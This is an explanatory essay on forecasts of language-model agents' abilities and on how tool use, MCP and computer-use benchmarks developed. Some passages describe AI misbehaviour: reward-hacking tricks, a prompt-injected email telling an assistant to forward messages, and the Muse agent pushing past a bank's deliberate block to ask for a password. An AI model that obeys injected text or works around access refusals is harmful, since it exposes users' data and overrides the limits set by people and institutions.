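# Forecasting what language-model agents will soon be able to do: tool use, long deliberation, communication between models and self-improvement

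## What did experts predict that language models would soon be able to do?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, until it usually predicts the next piece of text well. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has about four tokens for every three words. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so the model writes a letter or a computer program one token at a time. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a language model that was trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

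A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers run it in a loop with ordinary software called a scaffold. The model writes a structured request, or tool call, such as a web search or a computer command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is done or hits a limit. The scaffold also keeps notes, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works and anything that drops out of its text is lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that makes plans, handles several steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings (creating files, using the web, delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

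Many predictions about language models are too vague to turn out false. "AI will change office work," for example, gives no date and nothing to measure. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular forecasts, is more specific in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. People can disagree about how to check whether a company has reached that point, but it either happens or doesn't.

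A median is a date that the forecaster considers as likely to prove too early as too late. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2029, that alone does not make a median of mid-2028 wrong. How surprised the forecaster should be depends on the interval around the median. Half of all outcomes should fall between a good forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. The mode, or most likely year, can fall well before the median if the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Some forecasts are also conditional. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's group now makes its forecasts for a world in which companies go as fast as the technology allows. If governments slowed the companies down, a missed date would be weak evidence against the group's forecast.

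### From chatbots to bureaucracies

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a future history of the years 2022 to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced technology could go badly wrong. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and did the same for each later year.

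Its most relevant idea here is the "bureaucracy", Kokotajlo's name for a program that combines several calls to a language model, each with its own prompt (the instructions given to the model). In his example, a user asks for a USB stick. A small bureaucracy, the "smart buyer", searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and buys one. A larger bureaucracy takes the user's instruction and decides whether to use the smart buyer or another skill, such as building a professor's website from the professor's files. Part of what he called the dream was that a working app would also produce data for training better models.

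In the story, these programs exist in 2022 but are of little use. Hype is intense in 2023, though most of the apps still fail. Some begin to work in 2024 and can easily produce an impressive result, but getting an acceptable one every time is hard. Kokotajlo compared a single forward pass to a snap judgement. To get something more like reasoning, a bureaucracy has the model write notes to itself, with each pass leaving text for the next. In the story's 2024, these notes tend to drift off topic and end in gibberish.

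In this forecast, developers find a way forward in 2025 by having models run for longer before they answer, inside bureaucracies of various designs, and lose interest in making them bigger. They also train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The best-known result is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts do. By 2026 assistants do serious economic work and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, but world economic growth has not sped up.

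In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he explains that he asked what the obvious next step would be for each technology. A model that predicts text well can learn to generate it well, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can learn to write a lot of text while working towards an answer (the "notes to self", which others came to call chain of thought) and to run web searches as it goes. After that come frameworks in which one agent calls another and a third reviews the work. To predict the size of the models, he relied on trends, in particular Ajeya Cotra's projections of how the cost of training would fall.

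If each of the story's five yearly instalments had a 70 per cent chance of being roughly right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole story would have about a 17 per cent chance, and 70 per cent is generous. Kokotajlo conceded this point to Collier but defended the exercise because writing out the details sometimes shows that a future is more coherent than its author had assumed, or that it has a gap nobody can explain. It also keeps people from misunderstanding each other when they argue about phrases like "fast takeoff".

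The 2021 story's tone is so mild that a reader could miss how drastic its predictions were. Kokotajlo later commented that when he wrote it, his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was around 2029, and that AI systems take over from people in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He argued that the abilities they would need to do this were already present in the story's 2026, weak but growing quickly.

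### Extrapolating to 2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, based his forecast on numerical estimates. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, he described GPT2030, a hypothetical system with the abilities, speed and computing resources that he projected for large models in 2030.

He began by admitting that progress had surprised him, especially in mathematics, and he blamed the tendency to make what he called zeroth-order forecasts, in which people look at the best current system and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. To make a first-order forecast, a forecaster measures how fast performance has been rising, extends that rate into the future, and then considers what might slow it or speed it up. The names come from calculus. If P(t) is performance today, the zeroth-order forecast for h years ahead stays close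 to P(t), and the first-order forecast is P(t) + h × P′(t), where P′(t) is the current rate of improvement.

In his figures for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Google's model Minerva had reached 50 per cent, and scores had risen by more than 30 points in one year. The zeroth-order forecast is "a bit better than 50". Extending the trend in a straight line gives more than 80 per cent a year later and soon reaches the maximum of 100, so the forecaster has to judge when the rise will slow. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected 92 per cent by 2025.

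Kokotajlo replied that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model ought to speed it up substantially too, so GPT2030's abilities would appear before 2030. The method leaves out this feedback because it assumes a constant rate of progress.

Steinhardt expected superhuman ability in coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps in protein engineering. GPT-4 had already beaten a strong human baseline on interview-style coding problems. On a harder set of problems, the best score had risen from 7.8 per cent with one system to 25.5 per cent with a later one. Metaculus's median forecast for reaching 80 per cent on that set was 2027, and that score would put a model above all but the very best programmers. Steinhardt expected skill at hacking to follow from skill at coding, helped by a model's ability to search a huge codebase without getting bored. A hacker can also easily check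 whether an attack has worked, which provides good training data.

His test for mathematics was to give GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego, the same five theorem statements, drawn at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50 per cent chance that GPT2030 would solve a larger share than the median professor and take less than the median time on the ones it solved. This is a much better forecast than "superhuman at maths" because it is specific enough for a doubter to bet against.

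Despite these strengths, he expected GPT2030 to fail at some tasks that professionals find easy, even as it outperformed them at others. Different tasks are hard for a model trained on the internet than for a brain shaped by evolution, so he warned against picturing GPT2030 as a sped-up human.

### Speed and the number of copies

Steinhardt's median forecast was that models in 2030 would run at 5 times the speed of human thought, which he took to be 380 words a minute. His 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.5 and 20 times human speed, a range he said was probably too narrow. In April 2023 he had timed OpenAI's models as they counted upwards from one, and found that GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Bigger models run more slowly, but better chips and software speed them up, and he thought developers would see little practical benefit in going far beyond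 5 times human speed.

The figure of 380 words a minute is less certain than it looks, because it counts the abbreviated fragments in which people seem to think. In the study he used, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words a minute when written out as full sentences. He chose the lower number partly because it is close to reading and listening speeds. With the higher number, every "year of human work" in his forecast would shrink by a factor of eleven.

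His estimate of how many copies could run at once rests on a simple observation. Training a large model takes an enormous number of chips, and when training ends the company still has them. So the training bill, in arithmetic operations, gives a rough idea of how much the finished model can then do. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the sum goes like this:

- Training took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. Dividing gives about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes for the price of training, and each pass yields one token.
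- A person thinking at 380 words a minute, at 1.33 tokens a word, gets through about 505 tokens a minute.
- 9 × 10¹¹ tokens at 505 a minute take about 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes, or roughly 3,400 years.

The company could therefore run 3,400 copies at human speed for a year.

For 2030, he assumed 10²⁸ operations of training compute, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This lies between a published extrapolation of 4.7 × 10²⁸ and a Metaculus forecast of 2.3 × 10²⁷. The number of forward passes that the training compute could run grows more slowly, because more compute also allows a larger model, which needs more compute for each pass. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, model size grows with the square root of the compute. So does the number of passes, which therefore rises by a factor of about 180. He multiplied this by 4 because GPT-3 had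 been too large for its training compute, and arrived at 2.5 million years.

Then he marked the figure down, since developers might run short of text to train on. In place of 180 he guessed 100, and he reported 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. (The rounded steps multiply to nearer 1.4 million. With a range that wide it hardly matters.)

At 5 times human speed, a copy does a year's work in 2.4 months, so 1.8 million copies would do 1.8 million years of work in that time. Those years assume work around the clock, so about 40 million people working 2,000 hours a year would be needed to match that output over the same period. That is close to the labour force of Germany.

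The 2.4-month figure depends on the training budget and on an unstated assumption that the company either trained the model that quickly or has since acquired several times more chips. Chips that took a year to train the model would need about a year to perform the same number of operations again, however fast each copy ran. Steinhardt did think a determined company could find ten times more chips, so the figure is plausible.

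He also described a way to run fewer copies at higher speed. By splitting the network over many more chips, an operator can replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times faster, though total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that runs at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed and do a year of thinking in three days. Steinhardt wrote that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in those three days, but his own rule gives 14,400, which is 1.8 million divided by 125.

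### Tools, and how long before the model gets stuck

By mid-2023 developers had begun to train models to use tools, and ChatGPT had plugins that connected it to outside services. Steinhardt thought text and tools already let a model do a great deal, including running code, moving money and persuading a person to do something in the physical world. He expected companies to pay to improve these abilities because they are useful. He expected robots to lag, since data from the physical world is more expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at handling objects. He put a 40 per cent chance on a general-purpose model in 2030 being able to assemble a scale-replica Ferrari unaided. He also expected copies of a model to pool what each one learned, because they share the same weights.

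He was most cautious about autonomy. The models of 2023 could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and the quality collapsed. His very rough guess was that GPT2030 could do several human-equivalent days of work before someone had to reset or redirect it. At 5 times human speed, a person would need to check on it every few hours. He still expected it to outcompete most professionals in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. In machine learning, he expected it to run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and judged the results.

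Kokotajlo doubted that autonomy would stop at days. He thought an agent that could reliably work for a day on many different kinds of task would have learned general skills in staying on track and recovering from mistakes, and would very quickly progress to working for weeks and months. If he is right, agents will soon be able to work for longer than "several days", and the human supervisor in Steinhardt's picture won't be needed for long.

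### Superhuman coders in 2027

Kokotajlo built that expectation into *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote it one period at a time, like the 2021 story, but also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than 100 people and quantitative models. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors.

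"AI 2027" predicted that by mid-2025, agents would be able to order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, checking with the user before paying, but would struggle to gain wide use. Coding agents would be more useful, taking instructions over a workplace chat program and sometimes saving their users days of work. Research agents would spend half an hour searching the web to answer one question. The best agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month and still make mistakes.

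In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-1, has made the company's algorithmic research 50 per cent faster by early 2026. A week of research with AI, including time for experiments, yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. This speedup applies only to finding better methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better methods and the rest to more computing power. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 likens it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. Late in 2026, AI starts to take some jobs, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

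In January 2027 Agent-2, which never quite finishes training, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and research goes three times as fast as it would without AI. Agent-3 follows in March and reasons partly in "neuralese", internal states instead of words. It is a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research still goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments have to wait for chips and each additional coder helps less than the one before.

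By June the factor is 10, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. A superhuman AI researcher, better than people at every part of AI research, follows in August. Artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

The authors based their forecast for March 2027 largely on the trend in agents' time horizon, which is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. It had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months since. If the trend kept speeding up, the authors wrote, agents could succeed 80 per cent of the time by March 2027 on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

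The scenario depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. A steady 4-month doubling would multiply the horizon by 64 in two years. Starting from the horizons of early 2025, about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate, that yields only a week or two of work. The forecasters also acknowledge that it is unclear how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, includes a central path from the original model in which agents reach a horizon of about three working weeks, at 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026. The group's newer model, set to match the scenario's pace, puts the horizon at about a year. The scenario also included predictions that are easier to check, such as a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, and a research speed-up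 of 1.9 times by the end of 2026.

The title misled some people about what the authors believed. They regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The group's own model gave December 2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that he had added time for things the model might have missed. The authors also said that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they were mostly extending straight-line trends. In the story, AI begins to speed up AI research in 2027, and they thought the real pace from there could be up to five times slower or faster.

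### The case for a plateau

A month before *AI 2027* appeared, Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. He expected later models to score higher on benchmarks and be more pleasant to use without becoming correspondingly more useful. Each generation, he predicted, would feel like a smaller advance than the last, including models trained in 2029 with thousands of times more computation.

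His main reason was that a model can do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one in the same field, which no person who had mastered the first would do. Ruthenis therefore thought it too generous to speak of a "jagged frontier", as if a model were good in some fields and bad in others. He took such failures as a sign that a model is competent only at problems whose solutions are in its training data and at problems very close to those. In his view, a bigger model can solve more of these problems, so it is somewhat more useful and people take longer to notice that it lacks the general ability they read into it.

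He based his forecast about agents on this. He took real agency to mean staying on target far from anything familiar, when the task has become too complicated for memorised templates. He saw little improvement in this since GPT-3.5. Coding agents still broke down once a codebase got complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops. He expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that were reliable in fixed settings but failed elsewhere, and he expected no large gains in work where answers are hard to check. METR's rising curve did not change his mind, because its test tasks are cleaner than real work and he thought agents could not handle the mess.

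He also argued that if language models had even slight autonomy, the crude agent loops that hobbyists built in early 2023 would have brought it out, and nobody would need the increasingly elaborate scaffolds that followed. This is the weakest part of his case. An ability that is present but unreliable would also fail in a crude loop, since a long chain of steps breaks at the first bad one, and we would then expect better scaffolds to help.

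He forecast that by the 2030s language models would be very useful tools throughout the economy, but that there would be no broad agents and no autonomous engineers as productive as ten ordinary engineers. He thought some other approach would reach general intelligence instead, perhaps in 5 to 15 years, and he expected that to end in catastrophe. He did not expect long chains of reasoning to lead to models "solving" mathematics, but acknowledged that if they did, the rest of his predictions might also be wrong.

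Ruthenis and *AI 2027* reach different conclusions, but both expect training to work best where software can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. Steinhardt had made a similar prediction about where GPT2030 would be strong. Ruthenis and *AI 2027* disagree about whether the skill carries over to other kinds of work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, models become good enough at judging work with no clear right answer that they can go on learning from it. Ruthenis thought tricks of that kind would give a one-off gain. Performance on long, messy, unfamiliar tasks would therefore help show which view is right, while a high score on a tidy benchmark, even in coding, is consistent with both. Ruthenis's forecast is harder to score than that of *AI 2027* because it has few dates and no agreed line between a very good tool and a broad agent.

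The table gives the main predictions. The dates for *AI 2027* are those in the story, which run ahead of the authors' medians.

| Capability | Who | When predicted | By what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models run for longer, in bureaucracies, before answering | Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | 2025 |
| Assistants that do serious economic work | Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | 2026 |
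| Superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics | Steinhardt | June 2023 | 2030 |
| 5 times human speed, and 1.8 million years of work for the price of training | Steinhardt | June 2023 | 2030 |
| Several human-equivalent days of work without help | Steinhardt | June 2023 | 2030 |
| Computer-using agents that impress but are unreliable | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| AI makes algorithmic research 50 per cent faster | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
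| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | August 2027 |
| Useful tools, but no broad agents | Ruthenis, *A Bear Case* | March 2025 | The 2030s |

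## Have models learned to use tools as predicted?

Kokotajlo's "smart buyer" would place its order through tool calls. To see how tool calls work, suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to move Thursday's dentist appointment to the first free afternoon next week.

1. Before the model runs, the scaffold puts a description of each tool into the prompt: its name, what it does and what information it needs. Here there are two tools. `list_events` needs a start date and an end date, and `move_event` needs an event's number and a new time.
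2. The model continues the text with a request in a fixed format, such as `{"tool": "list_events", "start": "2026-12-10", "end": "2026-12-18"}`, and then stops.
3. The scaffold checks that the request matches the description and passes it to the calendar program.
4. The calendar returns a list, which the scaffold adds to the text. The dentist is event 8841, and there are meetings on Monday and Tuesday afternoon.
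5. The model runs again over the longer text and requests `move_event` for event 8841, with Wednesday at 2 p.m. as the new time. The calendar confirms the change. The model then writes a reply to the user instead of another request, and the loop ends.

Only the scaffold has direct access to the calendar, and it can run the model's request, refuse it or check with the user first. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, the error message also comes back as text, and the model can try again. But nobody has asked the dentist about the appointment, which is a worse mistake and produces no error message.

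### From worked examples to practice

The first popular method needed no training. In ReAct (October 2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues put one or two worked examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. Each example alternated between thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. The method beat systems trained for the same tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated shop.

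Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, trained tool use into the model's weights. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if seeing its result made the next words easier to predict. For example, a calculator's answer just before a percentage helps a lot, while a random search rarely does. The test was whether L⁻ − L⁺ was at least some threshold, where L⁺ is the prediction error with the call and its result, and L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result. They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls included. A month later OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let outside companies describe their services to the model so that it could call them during a conversation.

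These methods taught models what a tool call looks like and roughly when it helps, but gave them little practice at completing tasks. By 2025 the leading companies were teaching tool use mainly by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. OpenAI used this approach to train Deep Research, its web-research agent released in February 2025, and o3, a general model released two months later.

In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times with working tools, and software scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. In proportion to these differences, training makes the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts more likely and those it wrote in failed attempts less likely. It skips text that came from the tools. No one has to label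 which steps helped. Over thousands of tasks, habits that appear more often in successful attempts, such as reading a file before editing it, grow stronger. But the method only works on tasks that software can score, and it also strengthens any trick that gets a high score without completing the task.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has developers train whole systems by reinforcement learning in 2025, so he was right to the year.

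### Plugs and screens

Connecting AI assistants to services used to take separate software for each pair, so ten assistants and fifty services could need 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, sets a common format that each assistant and service adopts once, which reduces the 500 connectors to 60 implementations. Each service needs a small program, called an MCP server, that can list the service's tools, accept a request and return the result. The scaffold fetches the list and puts it in the prompt, but the model still has to choose the right tool.

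Many services have no such interface, or have owners who don't want one. Computer use doesn't need one. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click at certain coordinates or some keystrokes, and the scaffold performs the action and takes another screenshot. This works with almost any program a person can operate, but it is slower and can go wrong in more ways. A `move_event` request identifies the appointment exactly, but with a mouse the model has to find it on the screen, open it, pick a date from a pop-up calendar and press "save". A click a few pixels off can hit the wrong button, and the screen may have changed since the screenshot.

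Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so we can see what kinds of tools people give to agents. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. He found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub and in an MCP registry, and kept 19,388 after filtering, which included having a language model check each entry. The language model also sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something, and agreed with human checkers 81 per cent of the time.

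Stein had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers. Tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads in 16 months. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Only 36 per cent of the tools that developers published change anything, and about half just read information.

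Stein's figures are based on downloads, however, which are an imperfect measure of use. He counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with twenty tools for changing files and one for reading them would count almost entirely as action, even if agents mainly used the reading tool. His figures also leave out connectors built into chat apps, and they lean towards programmers, as software tools have 90 per cent of the downloads but about 80 per cent of recorded uses on the registry. The rise is probably real, since it was even steeper for tools from registered companies (from 21 to 71 per cent), but the 65 per cent figure does not show how much of their time agents spend changing things.

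Agents also help to build these tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. A server counted as AI-assisted if it had at least one sign, such as a saved change that named an AI as co-author or a settings file for a coding agent. This method misses AI assistance that left no trace, and it counts a server written entirely by an agent the same as one in which an agent fixed a single line. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 69 per cent of the AI-assisted servers, perhaps partly because it labels its work by default.

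### How well agents use a computer

OSWorld is the best-known test of computer use. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer. The agent sees screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes, and a script then checks whether the computer is in the right state.

*AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from 38 per cent for OpenAI's Operator that January. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61 per cent in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65 per cent in November. The forecast was therefore several months too early, a small error for a score rising so fast. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75 per cent, above the human score of 72.4, according to the blog Future Humanism (2026). By June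 the best models scored about 85 per cent, according to company figures collected by R&D World (2026).

Web research improved in a similar way. The questions in BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Deep Research answered about half of them when the test came out in April 2025. In June 2026, the best single agent in R&D World's table scored 88 per cent. Carrying out tasks on live websites is harder and can be expensive. Browser Use, a company that makes browser software for agents, reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80 per cent on 100 web tasks, 12 points above the next model. The run cost $581, or nearly $6 a task.

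A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few jobs consist of isolated two-minute tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It must follow a tutorial, read the right amount off messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find an employee number in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

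Claude Opus 4.8, which scored above 83 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6 per cent of these tasks in full. With credit for partial progress, it scored 54.8 per cent. It could handle menus and buttons, but it lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when it should have asked, and didn't check its work. The agents spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. A mostly correct expense claim may still be rejected, so the score for full completion better indicates whether someone could hand over the work.

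In June, the results looked rather like what Ruthenis's bear case would predict, with excellent scores on short, tidy tasks and poor ones on long, messy work. The gap has narrowed since. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 per cent with partial credit, according to a copy of Anthropic's results published by Tabbit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent for the company's September model at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's scores probably include partial credit too, since GPT-5.5 fully completed only about 13 per cent of the tasks in June. They come from a subset of tasks that can run offline, so they don't show which company's model is better.

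Errors in the tests account for some of the failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models judged every case, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. Ten of the 57 OSWorld failures were errors in the test. If that share held for a model that scores 85 per cent, such errors would account for between two and three of its 15 missing points. The share probably grows as models improve, because even a better model can't complete an impossible task. Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so they don't know how many passes were undeserved.

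### Coding agents caught on first

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to transform their profession. The AI Futures Project later graded its own predictions and judged both about right. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and showed it booking a trip, but few people adopted it. By September, Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year at its current rate, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The group conceded that people hadn't used agents through workplace chat as heavily as the scenario described.

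The same pattern held into the spring of 2026. Observer reported in its review of *AI 2027* that agentic browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity had struggled, and that a trial of selling Walmart goods through ChatGPT had gone poorly. Walmart did better with an assistant inside its own app. About half of the app's users had tried the assistant, and they spent 35 per cent more per order than other users, though people planning a big shop may have been more likely to open it.

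Meanwhile, coding agents had become part of the working day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, and the agent takes about ten actions per instruction. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20 per cent. Anthropic was studying its own product, used a language model to classify the sessions, and covered only people who chose to use the tool. Even so, someone who spends half the working week directing an agent that writes the code has a different job than before, as *AI 2027* predicted.

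The prediction about personal assistants began to look dated in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse. It can send emails, book travel and shop through connected services or a browser, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It reached the top of the American app charts within two weeks, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. Soon after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By November it had passed 10 million downloads. TelecomTalk's *Meta Muse AI App Surges in Popularity* notes that Muse asks for approval before it buys anything or sends an email. The assistants in *AI 2027* do the same. Like Walmart's assistant, Muse is also available inside an app that people already use, in this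 case WhatsApp.

OpenAI followed with Dots, agents that run all the time on their own computers in the cloud. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It might start investigating a software bug when someone mentions it in a work chat, or find an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval.

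The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Three million users is less than half a per cent of that, and download counts don't measure how many of the trips and purchases went right. *AI 2027* correctly predicted a slow start for personal assistants, but it lasted only about a year.

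### What still gets in the way

Better models have helped most with unfamiliar software. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code, running Fable, to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar. A few minutes later he saw it open his ordinary browser and go to the page, although he hadn't told it to control a browser and doubted that it could. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, provides more systematic evidence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the leading model at 26.2 per cent around the beginning of August 2026. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 53.9 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 51.4, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This doubling in about three months strongly suggests that models can do more than repeat familiar procedures, but the best still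 fails nearly half the time. Specialist programs are particularly difficult because a click that looks sensible can break something that matters many steps later.

Unclear instructions cause problems partly because training that rewards only finished tasks can discourage models from asking questions. Guessing is faster when the guess is right. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI model trained to fill in routine gaps itself, ask when the answer could change the result, and continue with other parts of the job while it waits. Users can help too. In Anthropic's data, 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in verifiable success, compared with about 30 per cent for people with at least a moderate grasp of the subject. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. But the classifier rated expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, so the comparison can't separate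 knowing the subject from explaining the task well.

Malicious text is harder to deal with. An email might tell the assistant with the dentist appointment to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The model receives the email and the user's request as tokens in the same text. Training can teach it to follow the request and ignore the email's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. Stein points out that the attack works only if the agent comes across the text, which is more likely on the open web, and has a tool that can do the damage. Criminals have already used manipulated agents to steal cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

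Fewer of these attacks may work on a better model, but attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in a thousand worked, someone who made a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. So developers also put limits in the surrounding software. When a Dot looks for useful work on its own initiative, it can only read, and a separate security layer controls what Muse can reach online. These limits work however vulnerable the model is, but they also make the agent less useful.

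Finally, an agent may be able to do a task but not be allowed to. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said that they do not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and the broker Charles Schwab said that it blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. Wells Fargo's new terms permit agents but treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The banks have good security reasons, since an agent with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. They also have a commercial motive, because agents could move idle savings to the accounts that pay the most interest, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. Outside banking, Amazon, Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out.

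Better models don't remove this obstacle, and they may give banks more reason to worry. In a test for The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, a reporter told Muse to access an account at OCBC, a Singapore bank that blocks agents. The site first denied Muse access, but Muse kept trying without further instructions until it reached the login page, then asked the reporter for her password. Users want this persistence when a website is faulty, but here the bank had deliberately refused access. Singapore's financial regulator is now planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which could let agents make transactions securely, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*

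## Does letting a model think for longer make it more capable?

Agents that lose track of their instructions, or guess instead of checking, might do better with more time to think. A model gets that time by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers. Each extra token adds computation, which researchers call inference-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

### Why extra tokens help

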